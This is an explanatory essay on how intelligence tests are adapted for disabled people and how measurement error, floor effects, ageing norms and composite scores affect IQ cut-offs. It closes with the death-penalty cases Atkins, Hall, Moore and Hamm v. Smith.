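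A question also no longer shows whose vocabulary is larger if nearly everyone can guess the answer, as when six-year-olds can work out the umbrella sign as easily as ten-year-olds. Other questions become harder because the word has no common sign. The examiner may then have to spell it on the fingers, so the child needs to know the written English word.

Translators could avoid every sign that resembles its meaning, but many ordinary ASL signs resemble their meanings, so the result would be strange ASL. Replacing the question would often be better. Having someone translate the signs back into English can catch errors, but it won't reveal whether a sign gives away the answer, because "umbrella" will come back as "umbrella". To find signs that do, translators need to try the questions on fluent signers of different ages and see which ones are unexpectedly easy or hard. They may then have to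 reorder the questions, since examiners stop after several failures in a row.

### Accommodation and modification

Most changes to tests are smaller than a translation. A school may print a test in large type, allow more time or have someone read the questions aloud. An accommodation, such as large type in a history examination for a pupil with poor eyesight, changes how a test is given but is meant to leave the construct the same. A modification changes the construct, as when a pupil uses a calculator in a test of mental arithmetic. A score from a modified test may still be useful to a teacher, but she can't compare it with other pupils' scores.

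The interaction hypothesis is the best-known proposal for checking whether a change to a test is fair. According to this hypothesis, a fair accommodation raises the scores of pupils with the relevant disability and hardly affects anyone else's. For example, large print helps pupils who can't read small print but not those with good eyesight.

To test this, researchers give both groups the test with and without the change. Ideally every pupil takes two equally difficult versions, one each way, and half of them start with the changed version so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. Here are invented average scores that fit the hypothesis:

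| Group | Ordinary test | Changed test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with the disability | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| Other pupils | 50 | 52 | 2 |

If the standard deviation is 10 points, the gains are 1.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. The gap between the groups falls from 15 points to 6. This suggests that the ordinary test contained an obstacle that mainly affected the disabled pupils. The remaining 6 points may come from a real difference in ability or another obstacle that the change did not remove.

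Another set of invented scores looks quite different:

| Group | Ordinary test | Changed test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with the disability | 35 | 43 | 8 |
| Other pupils | 50 | 58 | 8 |

Here the change helped everyone equally and the gap is still 15 points. If the school offers the change only to disabled pupils, it will compare their 43 with the others' 50, and the gap will appear to have shrunk to 7 points. The other pupils could fairly complain that they would have gained just as much. This pattern counts against giving the change to one group alone, but it doesn't show that the changed test is worse. The ordinary test's time limit may have been too short for everybody, in which case the school should extend it for all pupils.

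The first pattern can also be misleading. If the test has a maximum of 54 points, many of the other pupils may already score close to it and have little room to improve, so a harder test might show that they benefit too. More seriously, a change can produce this pattern and still alter the construct. A calculator in a test of mental arithmetic would help children who calculate badly far more than children who calculate well. Even when the gains are unequal, the test's makers still have to ask whether the change does part of the task they want to measure.

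### Extra time

Extra time is the accommodation hardest to reconcile with the interaction hypothesis. *Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (Sireci, Scarpati and Li, 2005) reviewed experiments and found that pupils without disabilities often scored higher with extra time too, although pupils with disabilities tended to gain more. The results varied a good deal, partly because the studies covered different disabilities and tests.

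The reviewers therefore proposed a weaker version of the hypothesis, known as a differential boost, in which both groups may benefit as long as the disabled pupils benefit more. If disabled pupils' scores rose from 35 to 45 and the other pupils' scores rose from 50 to 54, the result would contradict the original hypothesis but fit this one.

The weaker version is more realistic, since few time limits let all the other pupils finish comfortably. It is also easier to satisfy. It sets no minimum for how much larger the disabled pupils' gain has to be, and the other pupils can reasonably complain about the 4 points they could have had. If the test isn't meant to measure speed, giving everyone more time resolves that complaint, though some disabled pupils may need still more, for instance because they read braille. But on a test of how quickly someone can match symbols, speed is part of the construct,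 so extra time is a modification for anyone.

### Reading aloud

A pupil with dyslexia may know how to solve the marble problem but struggle to read it. If someone reads it to her, she still has to work out a third of twelve, subtract and add two. The mathematics test is meant to measure those steps, so reading aloud is an accommodation. The reader has to avoid stressing the important words or explaining what "a third" means. Reading aloud also doesn't suit some questions, such as a long equation that is easy to take in at a glance but hard to follow by ear.

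Reading the passage aloud to a pupil usually changes what a reading test measures. Reading involves turning print into words and then understanding them. A pupil who hears the passage no longer has to do the first part, so her score reflects how well she understands spoken language. A teacher who took it as a reading score could miss that she needs help with print.

Buzick and Stone (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*, combined earlier experiments on reading and mathematics tests. On reading tests, reading aloud raised scores for pupils with and without disabilities, but more for those with disabilities. On mathematics tests, the average gains were small for both groups. The differential boost was therefore clearer on reading tests, where reading aloud usually changes the construct. A school that relied on the boost alone would approve reading aloud for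 reading tests and might reject it for mathematics, which is nearly the opposite of the right decision.

Reading questions aloud produces only a small average gain in mathematics. Many mathematics questions contain few words, and many pupils with disabilities read well enough to understand them. A pupil who can't read the questions may still gain a great deal, so a school should look at her own reading difficulties before deciding whether to read the test aloud to her.

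Some reading tests are harder to classify. If the makers say their test measures only understanding, not the ability to turn print into words, reading the passage aloud could count as an accommodation. They would then have to accept that a pupil who can't read a word might get a high score. A compromise is to read only the questions aloud, so that the pupil knows what she has to answer but still has to read the passage herself.

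## What do tests measure when abilities are uneven or answers are hard to give?

Reading questions aloud helps pupils whose main difficulty is reading them. Many autistic people can see and hear the questions without difficulty, but they do very well on some kinds of problem and badly on others, so their total scores are hard to interpret. People with severe physical disabilities may work out an answer but be unable to say or point to it.

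### Autistic people on two intelligence tests

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a pattern with a piece missing and picks the piece that completes it. The test needs hardly any language, and in the general population its results agree well with broader intelligence tests. In *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence* (2007), Michelle Dawson and colleagues compared the Raven's and Wechsler scores of 38 autistic children. On average, the children ranked 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler, and some ranked more than 70 points higher. Non-autistic children showed no such gap, and comparing autistic and non-autistic adults gave a similar result.

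Near the middle of the scale, 30 percentile points equal about 12 IQ points. Outdated norms for Raven's could have produced such a gap, but they would have raised the non-autistic children's scores too. Dawson and colleagues concluded that psychologists had underestimated autistic people's intelligence. *Comparison of Measures of Ability in Adolescents with Intellectual Disability* cites two later studies that support this conclusion, though both came from the same Montreal research group.

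Sven Bölte and colleagues found a much smaller gap in 2009. They tested 48 autistic people and two comparison groups, and only autistic people with Wechsler IQs below 85 did better on Raven's. They recommended the Wechsler tests for more able autistic people, with Raven's as a possible addition for the others. But splitting the autistic group by Wechsler score exaggerates the difference between the two subgroups. Some people with low scores on one test were unlucky that day, and they tend to do better on any second test.

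So autistic people probably do better on Raven's than on the Wechsler test on average, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It is also unclear which test gives the better estimate of their intelligence. Raven's contains only one kind of problem, and autistic people may be especially good at it, as blind people are at remembering digits. The Wechsler test covers more, but it includes questions about social conventions. Many autistic children find these hard, which may have little to do with how well they reason.

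### Two children with the same total

The hypothetical test from earlier has four subtests, each with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose two are verbal and two are visual. Anna scores 10 on all four. Ben scores 7 on each verbal subtest and 13 on each visual one. Both have a total of 40, which corresponds to an IQ of 100.

Anna's total is a good guide to how she did on each subtest, but Ben's is not, because he scored one standard deviation below average on half of the test and one above average on the other half. A teacher who knew only his IQ would expect too much of him in a discussion and too little in geometry.

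Ben's total also depends on which subtests the publisher chose. If a third visual subtest replaced one of the verbal ones, his total would rise to 46 and his IQ to about 109. With three verbal subtests and one visual, his IQ would be about 91. Anna's IQ would be 100 with either set of subtests.

Publishers do make such replacements. The visual section of the WISC-IV, for instance, involved more reasoning and less handling of objects than the WISC-III's. Nader, Jelenic and Soulières (2015), in *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum*, compared 51 autistic children who took the new edition with 51 others who took the old one. The visual score was 6 points above the verbal score on the old edition and 20 points above it on the new one. Nader and colleagues matched the groups on total IQ, so their study can't show whether the new edition also changed the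 totals.

These are the average scores on the new edition:

| Group | Children | Verbal | Visual reasoning | Working memory | Processing speed | Total IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 51 | 86 | 106 | 88 | 92 | 91 |
| Asperger's syndrome | 15 | 111 | 101 | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Typically developing | 42 | 103 | 105 | 99 | 102 | 103 |

The autistic children did as well as typically developing children on visual reasoning, but their total IQ was about 13 points lower. By contrast, children with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic children whose speech had not been delayed, scored highest on the verbal section. Only about half of the children in the first group had an unusually high score on the matrix subtest, so a psychologist can't infer a child's profile from the diagnosis. Nader and colleagues included only autistic children with a total IQ of at least 70,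 so the results may not apply to those with lower scores.

### ADHD and children referred for testing

A psychologist could ignore Ben's total and report his verbal and visual scores separately, but separate scores come from fewer subtests and are less reliable. *Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample of Children* (Becker, Maurer and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much of the variation in each score on the newest edition reflects the ability it is named after. General intelligence accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the total, but with general intelligence set aside, the specific abilities accounted for only 16 to 18 percent of the variation in the five separate scores. A small difference between two of a child's separate scores therefore means little. A difference as large as Ben's deserves attention, and the psychologist can check it by giving him more subtests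 of each kind.

Becker and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the test works the same way in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They compared 91 German children who had ADHD with 91 children from the norm sample, matched on age, sex, migration background and either parents' education or type of school. The subtests measured the same set of abilities in both groups, with equal loadings but unequal intercepts. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the comparative fit index by 0.130, thirteen times the usual limit.

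Five of the ten subtests had unequal intercepts: Vocabulary, both working-memory subtests and both processing-speed subtests. Becker and colleagues suspect that children with ADHD score low because inattention and impulsiveness during the test keep them from performing to their capacity.

That may be right, but these children may also really have weaker working memory and slower processing. The test has only two subtests for each of these abilities, and both were affected, so neither could be used to check the other. The children with ADHD did worse than the others at repeating digits but not at remembering pictures, which fits neither explanation very well. Also, 63 of the 91 had a learning disorder, while none of the comparison group did, which could account for some of the difference in vocabulary.

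Researchers could test the same children with and without their usual medication. If the children scored higher with it, the unmedicated score would understate what they can do when they concentrate. It might still describe how they work in class on a day without medication.

Becker and colleagues also describe a study in which two subtests of the same edition, Coding and Digit Span, worked differently in autistic children. Another study compared children with ADHD, children with anxiety disorders and children with encephalopathy (a general term for disease of the brain), and found no bias between the groups. The study had no healthy comparison group, so the test could have been biased against all three groups equally.

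Psychologists often test children before any diagnosis, because a teacher or parent is worried about them. Taylor (2019), in *Structural Validity Evidence of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children- Fifth Edition*, analysed the scores of African-American pupils whom one city's schools had referred for evaluation. A model with four abilities fitted better than the publisher's model with five, which supports critics of the test's structure. Taylor, a school psychologist, advised interpreting only the total score.

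Her advice makes sense for a child like Anna, but following it would hide the most useful thing to know about Ben. She also checked for invariance only between boys and girls, so her study doesn't show whether a referred pupil and a norm-sample pupil with the same score have the same ability.

### The same kind of puzzle in two formats

Some autistic children speak so little that psychologists call them untestable. *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated* (Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues, 2015) reports on 30 such children aged 6 to 12 at two special schools in Montreal. Twelve used no meaningful words, and many could not point. The researchers tried every WISC-IV subtest that doesn't need a spoken answer. None could complete the test, and only six completed any subtest.

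The children also took a version of Raven's in which each pattern is a board with a hole, and the child fills the hole with one of six loose pieces. The examiner gave no spoken instructions. If a child stacked the pieces or tried them all in turn, the examiner first practised with the child on ordinary jigsaw puzzles until the child understood that one piece belonged in the hole.

Twenty-six of the 30 completed this version. Seventeen scored at or above the 5th percentile, which corresponds to an IQ of about 75, and eight scored at or above the 50th. Only six of the children had completed the WISC-IV's own matrix subtest. Most of the others could evidently do matrix problems in some form, so their failure to complete the Wechsler subtest didn't show that they couldn't.

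The result doesn't show which change helped, because the board version differed in its instructions, practice and way of answering. The way of answering may matter a good deal. Courchesne and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a puzzle version raised the scores of autistic children labelled as severely intellectually disabled, while typical children did as well on paper as with the puzzle. The interaction hypothesis predicts this pattern for a fair accommodation.

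A good Raven's score would be a good reason for a school to offer a child harder work, but it does not show that the child has average intelligence overall.

### Answering without pointing

Cerebral palsy is an impairment of movement and posture caused by an injury to the developing brain. *A validation and acceptability study of cognitive testing* (Karlsson, Honan and colleagues, 2022) reports that about half of people with cerebral palsy also have an intellectual disability, but fewer than a third of children with the condition take part in standardised assessments. About one in five people with cerebral palsy would struggle to point at a picture, according to *Assessment of Cognition and Language Using Alternative Response Modalities* (Stadskleiv, Latham and colleagues, 2025). The same paper describes a woman who was thought to have a profound intellectual disability until researchers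 tested her in her mid-fifties. They found that her disability was moderate and that she urgently needed a communication aid, which nobody had offered her.

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to adapt, because the test-taker only has to indicate one of a few pictures. In partner-assisted scanning, the examiner points to the pictures one at a time and asks "is it this one?", and the person signals yes or no, for instance by looking up or down. In eye-pointing, the examiner holds up a transparent sheet with a picture in each corner and looks through it to see which one the person is looking at. A computer with an eye-tracking camera can also register a choice when the person looks at a picture for long enough.

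These methods can also make scores too high, because an examiner may stress the word "this" at the right picture or glance at it. In a study by Stadskleiv and colleagues, 39 students read or watched instructions, then used scanning or eye-pointing to give a language test to people acting as test-takers. Each student made between zero and about 80 procedural errors. The researchers concluded that beginners can learn the methods, but some evidently need more than instructions.

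Examiners may also drop time limits, because a slow answer can come from slow muscles. But the norms of a timed subtest then no longer apply, and a child who needs twenty seconds to move can use that time to think. Using a test designed without time limits is simpler.

A few small studies, with 27 to 48 participants each, compared these ways of answering in typically developing people and found no significant effect on scores. This suggests the new response channel adds little difficulty for people who can easily point. People who can't point often have no meaningful score from the ordinary version of the test to compare with.

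In *Eye-tracking as a measure of receptive vocabulary in non-verbal children*, Singh, Raman and colleagues (2025) tested 15 children with severe cerebral palsy and almost no speech. The children took a 40-word Malay vocabulary test in the ordinary way, choosing one of four pictures for each word. In a later session, after practising with games, they took it again by eye-tracking. Their average score rose from 15.3 to 19.7, a difference that chance could explain.

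The averages hide some very large individual changes. Two children rose from 0 to 36 and 34. Random pointing would yield about 10 right answers, so these children clearly knew the words. One of them was a boy of six whose score of 36 was above the average of 31.6 for his age. Since the initial zeros were well below what random pointing would yield, both children had probably given hardly any usable answers at first. "Could not be tested" would have been a more accurate record than a score.

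Five other children did worse with eye-tracking, and one child's score fell from 23 to 5. Singh and colleagues blame fatigue and wandering attention. They excluded five more children because the camera could not be set up for their gaze. Practice may explain some of the smaller gains, since everyone took the eye-tracking version second and typically developing children also improved, by 2.6 points.

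When a child has two very different scores, the higher one usually deserves more weight if it is far above what guessing would produce. But always taking the higher score would slightly overestimate children's abilities, because the children in the norm sample had only one attempt.

### Patients who do not respond at all

After a severe brain injury, some patients open their eyes and seem awake but show no sign of awareness, a condition called a vegetative state. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman in this state using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. They sometimes asked her to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates areas involved in planning movement, and imagining the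 walk activates areas involved in finding one's way. The woman's brain showed the same patterns.

Critics objected that hearing the word "tennis" might activate these areas without any intention on her part. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full half-minute until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should fade quickly. The reply is fairly convincing, and it shows why these tasks require sustained effort.

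Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results from 353 adults at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Of these, 241 followed no commands at the bedside. Some were in a coma or vegetative state, while others showed slight signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The centres gave them tasks like imagining tennis or opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which uses electrodes on the scalp), or both.

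| Method | Patients | Responded to commands |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| EEG only | 101 | 13 (13%) |
| Both | 79 | 36 (46%) |
| Total | 241 | 60 (25%) |

Even among patients classed as unconscious in the bedside examination, 28 of 140 responded. But the figure of a quarter is not an estimate for all such patients, because those with older injuries had survived long enough to reach a specialised centre, and relatives had enrolled many of them. The rate also ranged from 2 to 45 percent between centres.

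Some of the 60 may be false positives. The centres tried to prevent these by automating the analysis, correcting for multiple comparisons and using tasks that take minutes of effort. Still, patients who had both tests had two chances of a false positive, since they counted as responders if either test was positive. If each method had a false-positive rate of 5 percent and the errors were independent, about 16 of the 241 patients would seem to respond even if none could. The rate would have to be about 20 percent to produce all 60. Bodien and colleagues do not report a measured false-positive rate for their patients, but the safeguards make one that high unlikely. A bigger worry is that fMRI and EEG hardly agreed on which patients responded, perhaps because alertness fluctuates or the two methods measure different things.

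False negatives are a much bigger problem. Another 112 patients did follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, and the brain tests detected a response in only 43 (38 percent). Imagining tennis for minutes requires more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once. Some healthy volunteers also failed the tests in the centres' earlier studies, where 70 to 100 percent responded.

Suppose a patient has a 25 percent chance of being able to follow commands, and a test detects 38 percent of patients who can and never gives a false positive. After a negative result, the patient still has a 17 percent chance of being able to follow commands. Doctors can repeat the test on another day, when the patient may be more alert, but real tests can give false positives, and each repetition adds another chance of one.

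## How far can a score near a cut-off be trusted?

Even someone who can see, hear and speak without difficulty may get an IQ score that is several points too high or too low. An error of that size rarely matters near 100, but near 70 it can change a person's legal status, because clinicians, schools and courts commonly treat 70 as the upper limit for intellectual disability. For example, an agency may support a man who scores 69 and turn away one who scores 71.

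About 14 percent of people score between about 70 and 85, a range psychologists call borderline. About as many people have IQs between 70 and 75 as below the cut-off of 70, so a test that scored everyone 5 points too low would roughly double the number of people below it. Until 1973, the main American association for professionals in this field set the cut-off much higher, at about 85.

### The standard error of measurement

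The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the typical size of the random error in one person's score. It depends on the standard deviation (SD) of the scale and on the test's reliability:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

On the IQ scale, a test with a reliability of 0.95 has a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 SEMs either side of the score, so for a score of 72 it runs from about 65 to 79.

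*Muddling Through the Measurement of IQ*, a 2018 commentary, complains that lawyers and psychologists often explain these statistics imprecisely or wrongly. Intervals built in this way contain the true score of about 95 in 100 people tested, where the true score is the average a person would get over very many independent testings. It doesn't follow that this person's true score has a 95 percent chance of lying between 65 and 79. More people have a true score of 74 than of 70, so a score of 72 is more likely to come from an unlucky 74 than from a lucky 70. A second method allows for this by moving the estimate towards the population average:

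estimated true score = 100 + 0.95 × (72 − 100) = 73.4

The standard error around this estimate is SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or about 3.3 points, which gives an interval from about 67 to 80. The two intervals are similar, but they lead to different answers near the cut-off. The chance of a true score of 70 or below seems to be about 28 percent if we centre the error on 72, and about 15 percent if we centre it on 73.4.

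The second method suits clinicians, who have to estimate a person's ability from a score, but it assumes that the person comes from a population that averages 100. A clinician who tests only pupils from a special class that averages 75 should move the estimate towards 75 instead of 100.

Both intervals are probably too narrow. Publishers usually calculate reliability from how consistently people answer within one sitting, which leaves out differences between days, examiners and tests. In a 2008 review of studies that retested people with IQs under 80, Simon Whitaker found that 14 percent of full-scale IQs had changed by 10 points or more. With an SEM of 3.4, measurement error alone would change only about 4 percent of scores by that much. Some people's abilities may have changed, though, because the tests were almost three years apart on average.

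### When a test runs out of easy items

A floor effect occurs when a test has too few easy items to tell low scorers apart. Each Wechsler subtest has an average of 10 and a lowest possible score of 1, which is three standard deviations below average. A child who answers nothing and a child who answers several easy questions may both get a 1.

The floor can also lift a total over the cut-off. In the earlier four-subtest example, suppose a girl scores 9 on two subtests and performs four SDs below average on the other two. Without a floor, she would score −2 on each of those, giving a total of 14 and an IQ of about 62. Because the lowest possible score is 1, her total is 20 and her IQ about 71.

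David Hessl and colleagues proposed a solution in 2009. They studied 217 children with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability in which the body makes too little of one protein. Between 65 and 94 percent of the boys scored at the floor, depending on the subtest. The researchers obtained the norm sample's raw results from the publisher and calculated how many SDs each child's raw score was from the average for that age, with no lower limit. The new scores agreed better with the children's everyday functioning and protein levels than the old ones did. Andrea Sansone and colleagues reported similar benefits for the Stanford-Binet in 2014, in 106 people with fragile X syndrome and 205 autistic people.

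The better agreement suggests that the floor had been hiding real differences. But the method adds no easier questions, so two children of the same age who answer nothing still get the same score. A result five SDs below average also can't be read as a rank, because the norm sample contains nobody that low. The method is useful for comparing children with severe disabilities or following one child over time. Using it to decide who falls below 70 would require evidence that it is better than the ordinary score at identifying people who need support.

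### Child and adult scales

At 16, a student can take either the child or the adult Wechsler scale. In a 2010 study, Gordon and colleagues gave both to seventeen 16-year-olds in special education. The students' average IQ was almost 12 points higher on the adult scale. In the 1980s, Herman Spitz had reported a similar gap between older editions of the two scales. A student could therefore lose a diagnosis of intellectual disability by moving from one test to the other, with no change in ability.

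At least one of the scales must be wrong for these students, but comparing them doesn't show which. The adult scale was about six years older, and old norms inflate scores, but this would explain only about 2 of the 12 points. Floor effects may explain some of the rest. The study was also small, and the gap may differ for people with borderline scores.

For an adult who claims a lifelong disability, the gap makes the records hard to interpret. The two tests give different results, so a rise from 65 at school to 76 in adulthood might be mistaken for evidence that the school was wrong or that the adult has improved.

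### Ageing norms

Through most of the twentieth century, performance on intelligence tests in the United States rose by about 3 IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. At that rate, the average person scores about 106 on a test that was normed twenty years ago, and someone who would score 70 against people today scores about 76.

The usual correction for the Flynn effect subtracts 0.3 points from a score for every year since the test's makers collected the norms. Lawyers in a Florida death penalty case filed articles from both sides of the dispute over this correction in an *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022). Leigh Hagan and colleagues argued in 2010 against adjusting scores this way in capital cases, while Jack Fletcher and colleagues supported it.

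Opponents of the correction point out that psychologists rarely adjust scores in ordinary practice. They also object that a population's average gain may not apply to one person, but the correction concerns the norm sample's average rather than any change in the person. A better objection is that the gain may be larger or smaller near 70 than near 100, and may have slowed since the correction became common. A psychologist can report both the original and the corrected score, but a court that uses a fixed limit still has to choose one.

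### Atkins, Hall and Moore

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) lists the three criteria the Court took from medical definitions: intellectual functioning well below average, significant limitations in everyday skills, and onset before age 18. The Court left the states to decide how to apply them. At Daryl Atkins's trial, one psychologist had put his IQ at 59, and another had thought his intelligence was at least average.

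Florida did not let a prisoner present other evidence of intellectual disability unless he had scored 70 or below on an IQ test. Freddie Hall had seven valid scores between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the US Supreme Court struck down this rule because it ignored measurement error. A court may still use a limit of 70, but if the error range of a prisoner's score reaches 70, it must let him present other evidence.

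In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), the prisoner had a score of 74 with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas appeals court thought his true IQ lay in the upper part of this range because he had probably been depressed and made little effort during the test. The Supreme Court ruled that such details could not narrow the range. The result also depended on which scores a court accepted. Six credited scores averaged 70.66, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the Texas court accepted only two, 74 and 78, which average 76. In 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that Moore was intellectually disabled.

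### Joseph Smith's five scores

Joseph Smith killed a man during a robbery in Alabama in 1997, and the trial court sentenced him to death. To avoid execution he had to show, among other things, that it was more likely than not that he had "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)". These are his scores in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), with the error ranges it gives:

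| Test | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| At school (two tests) | 75 and 74 | not given |
| Before sentencing, 1998 | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| By Smith's expert | 78 | 72 to 83 |
| By the state's expert, 2017 | 74 | 70 to 79 |

The ranges are not comparable, because the one for 72 is a 68 percent interval (one SEM of 3 points either side) and the other two are 95 percent intervals. A 95 percent interval for 72 would run from about 66 to 78. The choice of confidence level also matters for the last score, whose 95 percent interval reaches 70 but whose 90 percent interval stops at 71. *Hall* did not specify which level to use.

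A federal district court called Smith's a "close case". It noted that his lowest score could mean an IQ of 69, considered how he had coped in everyday life, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama disagreed that the case was close, and argued in its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, *Hamm, Commissioner AL DOC v. Smith* (2025), that nobody could conclude from his five scores that his IQ was probably 70 or below.

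The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case by 5 votes to 4 without deciding that question, leaving the ruling in Smith's favour in place. The dismissal leaves the question to the states, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual disability geography and a life or death decision* (2026).

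### What do five scores of 75 add up to?

Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing, advised in 2012 never to average a person's scores from several tests. He thought the median was more appropriate and a composite score better still. A composite treats the tests as parts of one large test and measures how unusual the person's total is.

Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simple Averaging*, give the formula for such a composite. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, it becomes

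composite = 100 + 15 × (sum of z) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

where z is the distance of each score from 100, in SDs. A score of 75 has a z of −25/15, or −1.67, so five of them sum to −8.33. If the tests correlate at 0.9, the square root is √(5 + 20 × 0.9) = √23, or 4.80. Dividing gives −1.74, and the composite is 100 − 26.1, or about 74.

Someone who scores 75 on each of five tests has a composite score below 75, because people who do badly on one test usually do a little better on another. About 4.8 percent of people score 75 or below on a single test, but only 4.1 percent average 75 or below across five. For the same reason, an average underestimates people who score well above 100 on every test.

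The composite is also more precise. If each test has a reliability of 0.95, Weber and colleagues' second formula gives the composite a reliability of (5 × 0.95 + 18) / (5 + 18), or 0.989. The SEM falls from 3.4 points to 1.6. The 95 percent interval is about 71 to 77, compared with 68 to 82 for a single score of 75. Combining the scores therefore moves the estimate closer to the cut-off but makes a true score below it less likely.

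Few people seem to know that a composite of above-average scores can be higher than their simple average. Weber and colleagues asked 75 people with some training in psychology to combine three scores that were 1, 2 and 3 SDs above average, on tests that correlated at 0.5. The correct composite is 137, but 58 of them answered 130, the simple average. Most were students, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced examiners.

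Here are the main ways of summarising Smith's scores:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the range given for his lowest score | 69 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.6 | 69.2 |
| Highest score | 78 |

The composite depends heavily on the correlations between tests, some of which are unknown. In a brief supporting Alabama, the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (2025) cited a correlation of 0.88 between the child and adult tests Smith took before his trial, and 0.90 between the two tests he took later. It found no published correlation between the older tests and the newer ones. If tests from the same period correlate at about 0.9, his composite would fall to 70 only if the older and newer tests correlated at about 0.5. Childhood and adult IQs usually correlate more strongly than that,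 so a composite between 72 and 74 is more plausible.

The foundation avoided the problem by calculating two composites. For the older tests, it estimated a true score of 73.3 (interval 70 to 77) and a 6 percent chance of an IQ in the qualifying range. For the newer tests, it estimated a true score of 75.7 (interval 72 to 79) and a 0.1 percent chance. It offered these figures as an illustration and admitted that it had found no independent discussion of whether the method was appropriate.

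These probabilities imply too much certainty, because they allow for random error but not for errors that the tests share, such as ageing norms. The test Smith took in 1998 came out in 1981, and subtracting 0.3 points for each of those 17 years would lower his 72 to about 67.

### Should a court have to combine the scores?

In the principal dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the lower courts had used no defensible method. A true score is more likely to lie near the middle of an interval than near either end, so the bottom of the range for Smith's lowest score was a poor estimate of his IQ. Alito gave the example of a pupil who takes a test once a year for twelve years, scoring 71 once and between the 80s and 100 every other time. The 71 would be a fluke, but a court that looked only at the lowest score would still have to examine the pupil's everyday functioning. Alito would have accepted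 a composite, a median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster.

His statistical point is right. Smith had to prove that his IQ was probably 70 or below, and one score compatible with 69 does not prove that. But the appeals court had already rejected the lowest-score rule in its reply to the Supreme Court's 2024 request for an explanation, and said it had considered all the evidence together.

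Alito's preference for higher scores is less convincing. He relied on writers who say that tiredness, anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score, but that nothing makes a test overestimate intelligence. Old norms inflate scores, and practice and lucky guesses can too. Ray (2009), in *Ethical Implications of Practice Effects on Mental Retardation Claims in Capital Cases*, warns that repeating the same test can produce practice effects. Practice probably added little to Smith's scores, since he took most of the tests many years apart.

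In *Hamm v. Smith*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave a more modest reason for dismissing the case. Alabama had never told the trial court that the court had to combine the scores. None of the three experts, including the state's own, had combined them, and no legislature or appeals court appeared to require it. All the parties agreed that the Constitution does not prescribe one formula. She was reluctant to choose between methods that nobody had tested in the case.

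She also cited a disability association's claim that when scores cluster far below 100, the true score is probably lower still. The association called this regression to the mean, but regression moves an estimate towards 100, as it moved 72 to 73.4. A composite does fall below the average of the scores, but for the different reason given above. The mistake tends to support Sotomayor's worry about judges settling such questions without expert evidence. Alito wanted to send the case back so that the lower courts could hear that evidence, which would have dealt with her objection but delayed the case further.

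### Can everyday functioning correct an IQ score?

Adaptive functioning means how well someone manages ordinary life, including communication, money, work and personal safety. Everyone agrees it is a separate criterion for intellectual disability. The harder question in Smith's case was whether poor adaptive functioning can also help show that his intellectual functioning was low enough when his IQ scores did not.

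The district court relied on Smith's trouble living independently, his social difficulties and his poor schoolwork. The state's expert pointed out that Smith could read at about the level of a sixteen-year-old and that his subtest scores were uneven, which the expert thought more typical of a learning disability. A composite score of 74 would hide that unevenness, as Ben's total of 100 did.

Alito thought the district court had made the same mistake as the Texas court in *Moore*. The Texas court had used a prisoner's depression on the day of the test to place his IQ in the upper part of an interval, and in Alito's view the district court had used another prisoner's trouble buying groceries to place his in the lower part. Sotomayor replied that the district court had accepted each interval as it stood and then considered other evidence of intellectual functioning. She cited the American Psychiatric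 Association's diagnostic manual, according to which someone with an IQ above 70 may function like people with lower IQs.

They disagree about what "intellectual functioning" means. If it means IQ, as the words in brackets in Alabama's definition suggest, everyday difficulties are weak evidence about it, because poverty, mental illness or a violent home can cause them too. If it means reasoning and judgement more generally, an IQ test measures only part of it, and a person's conduct outside the test is relevant. The American Psychological Association (2025) takes the broader view and says a diagnosis needs clinical judgement of all the relevant data. Kronick (2025) goes further and argues that adaptive functioning matters most for a prisoner's culpability.

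The broader view fits the purpose of a diagnosis better, but it lets the same difficulties count towards two criteria. A court can reduce this double counting by asking for evidence about reasoning, such as whether the person could follow a new instruction or foresee an obvious danger. Being unable to keep a bank account is less informative unless the court knows why.

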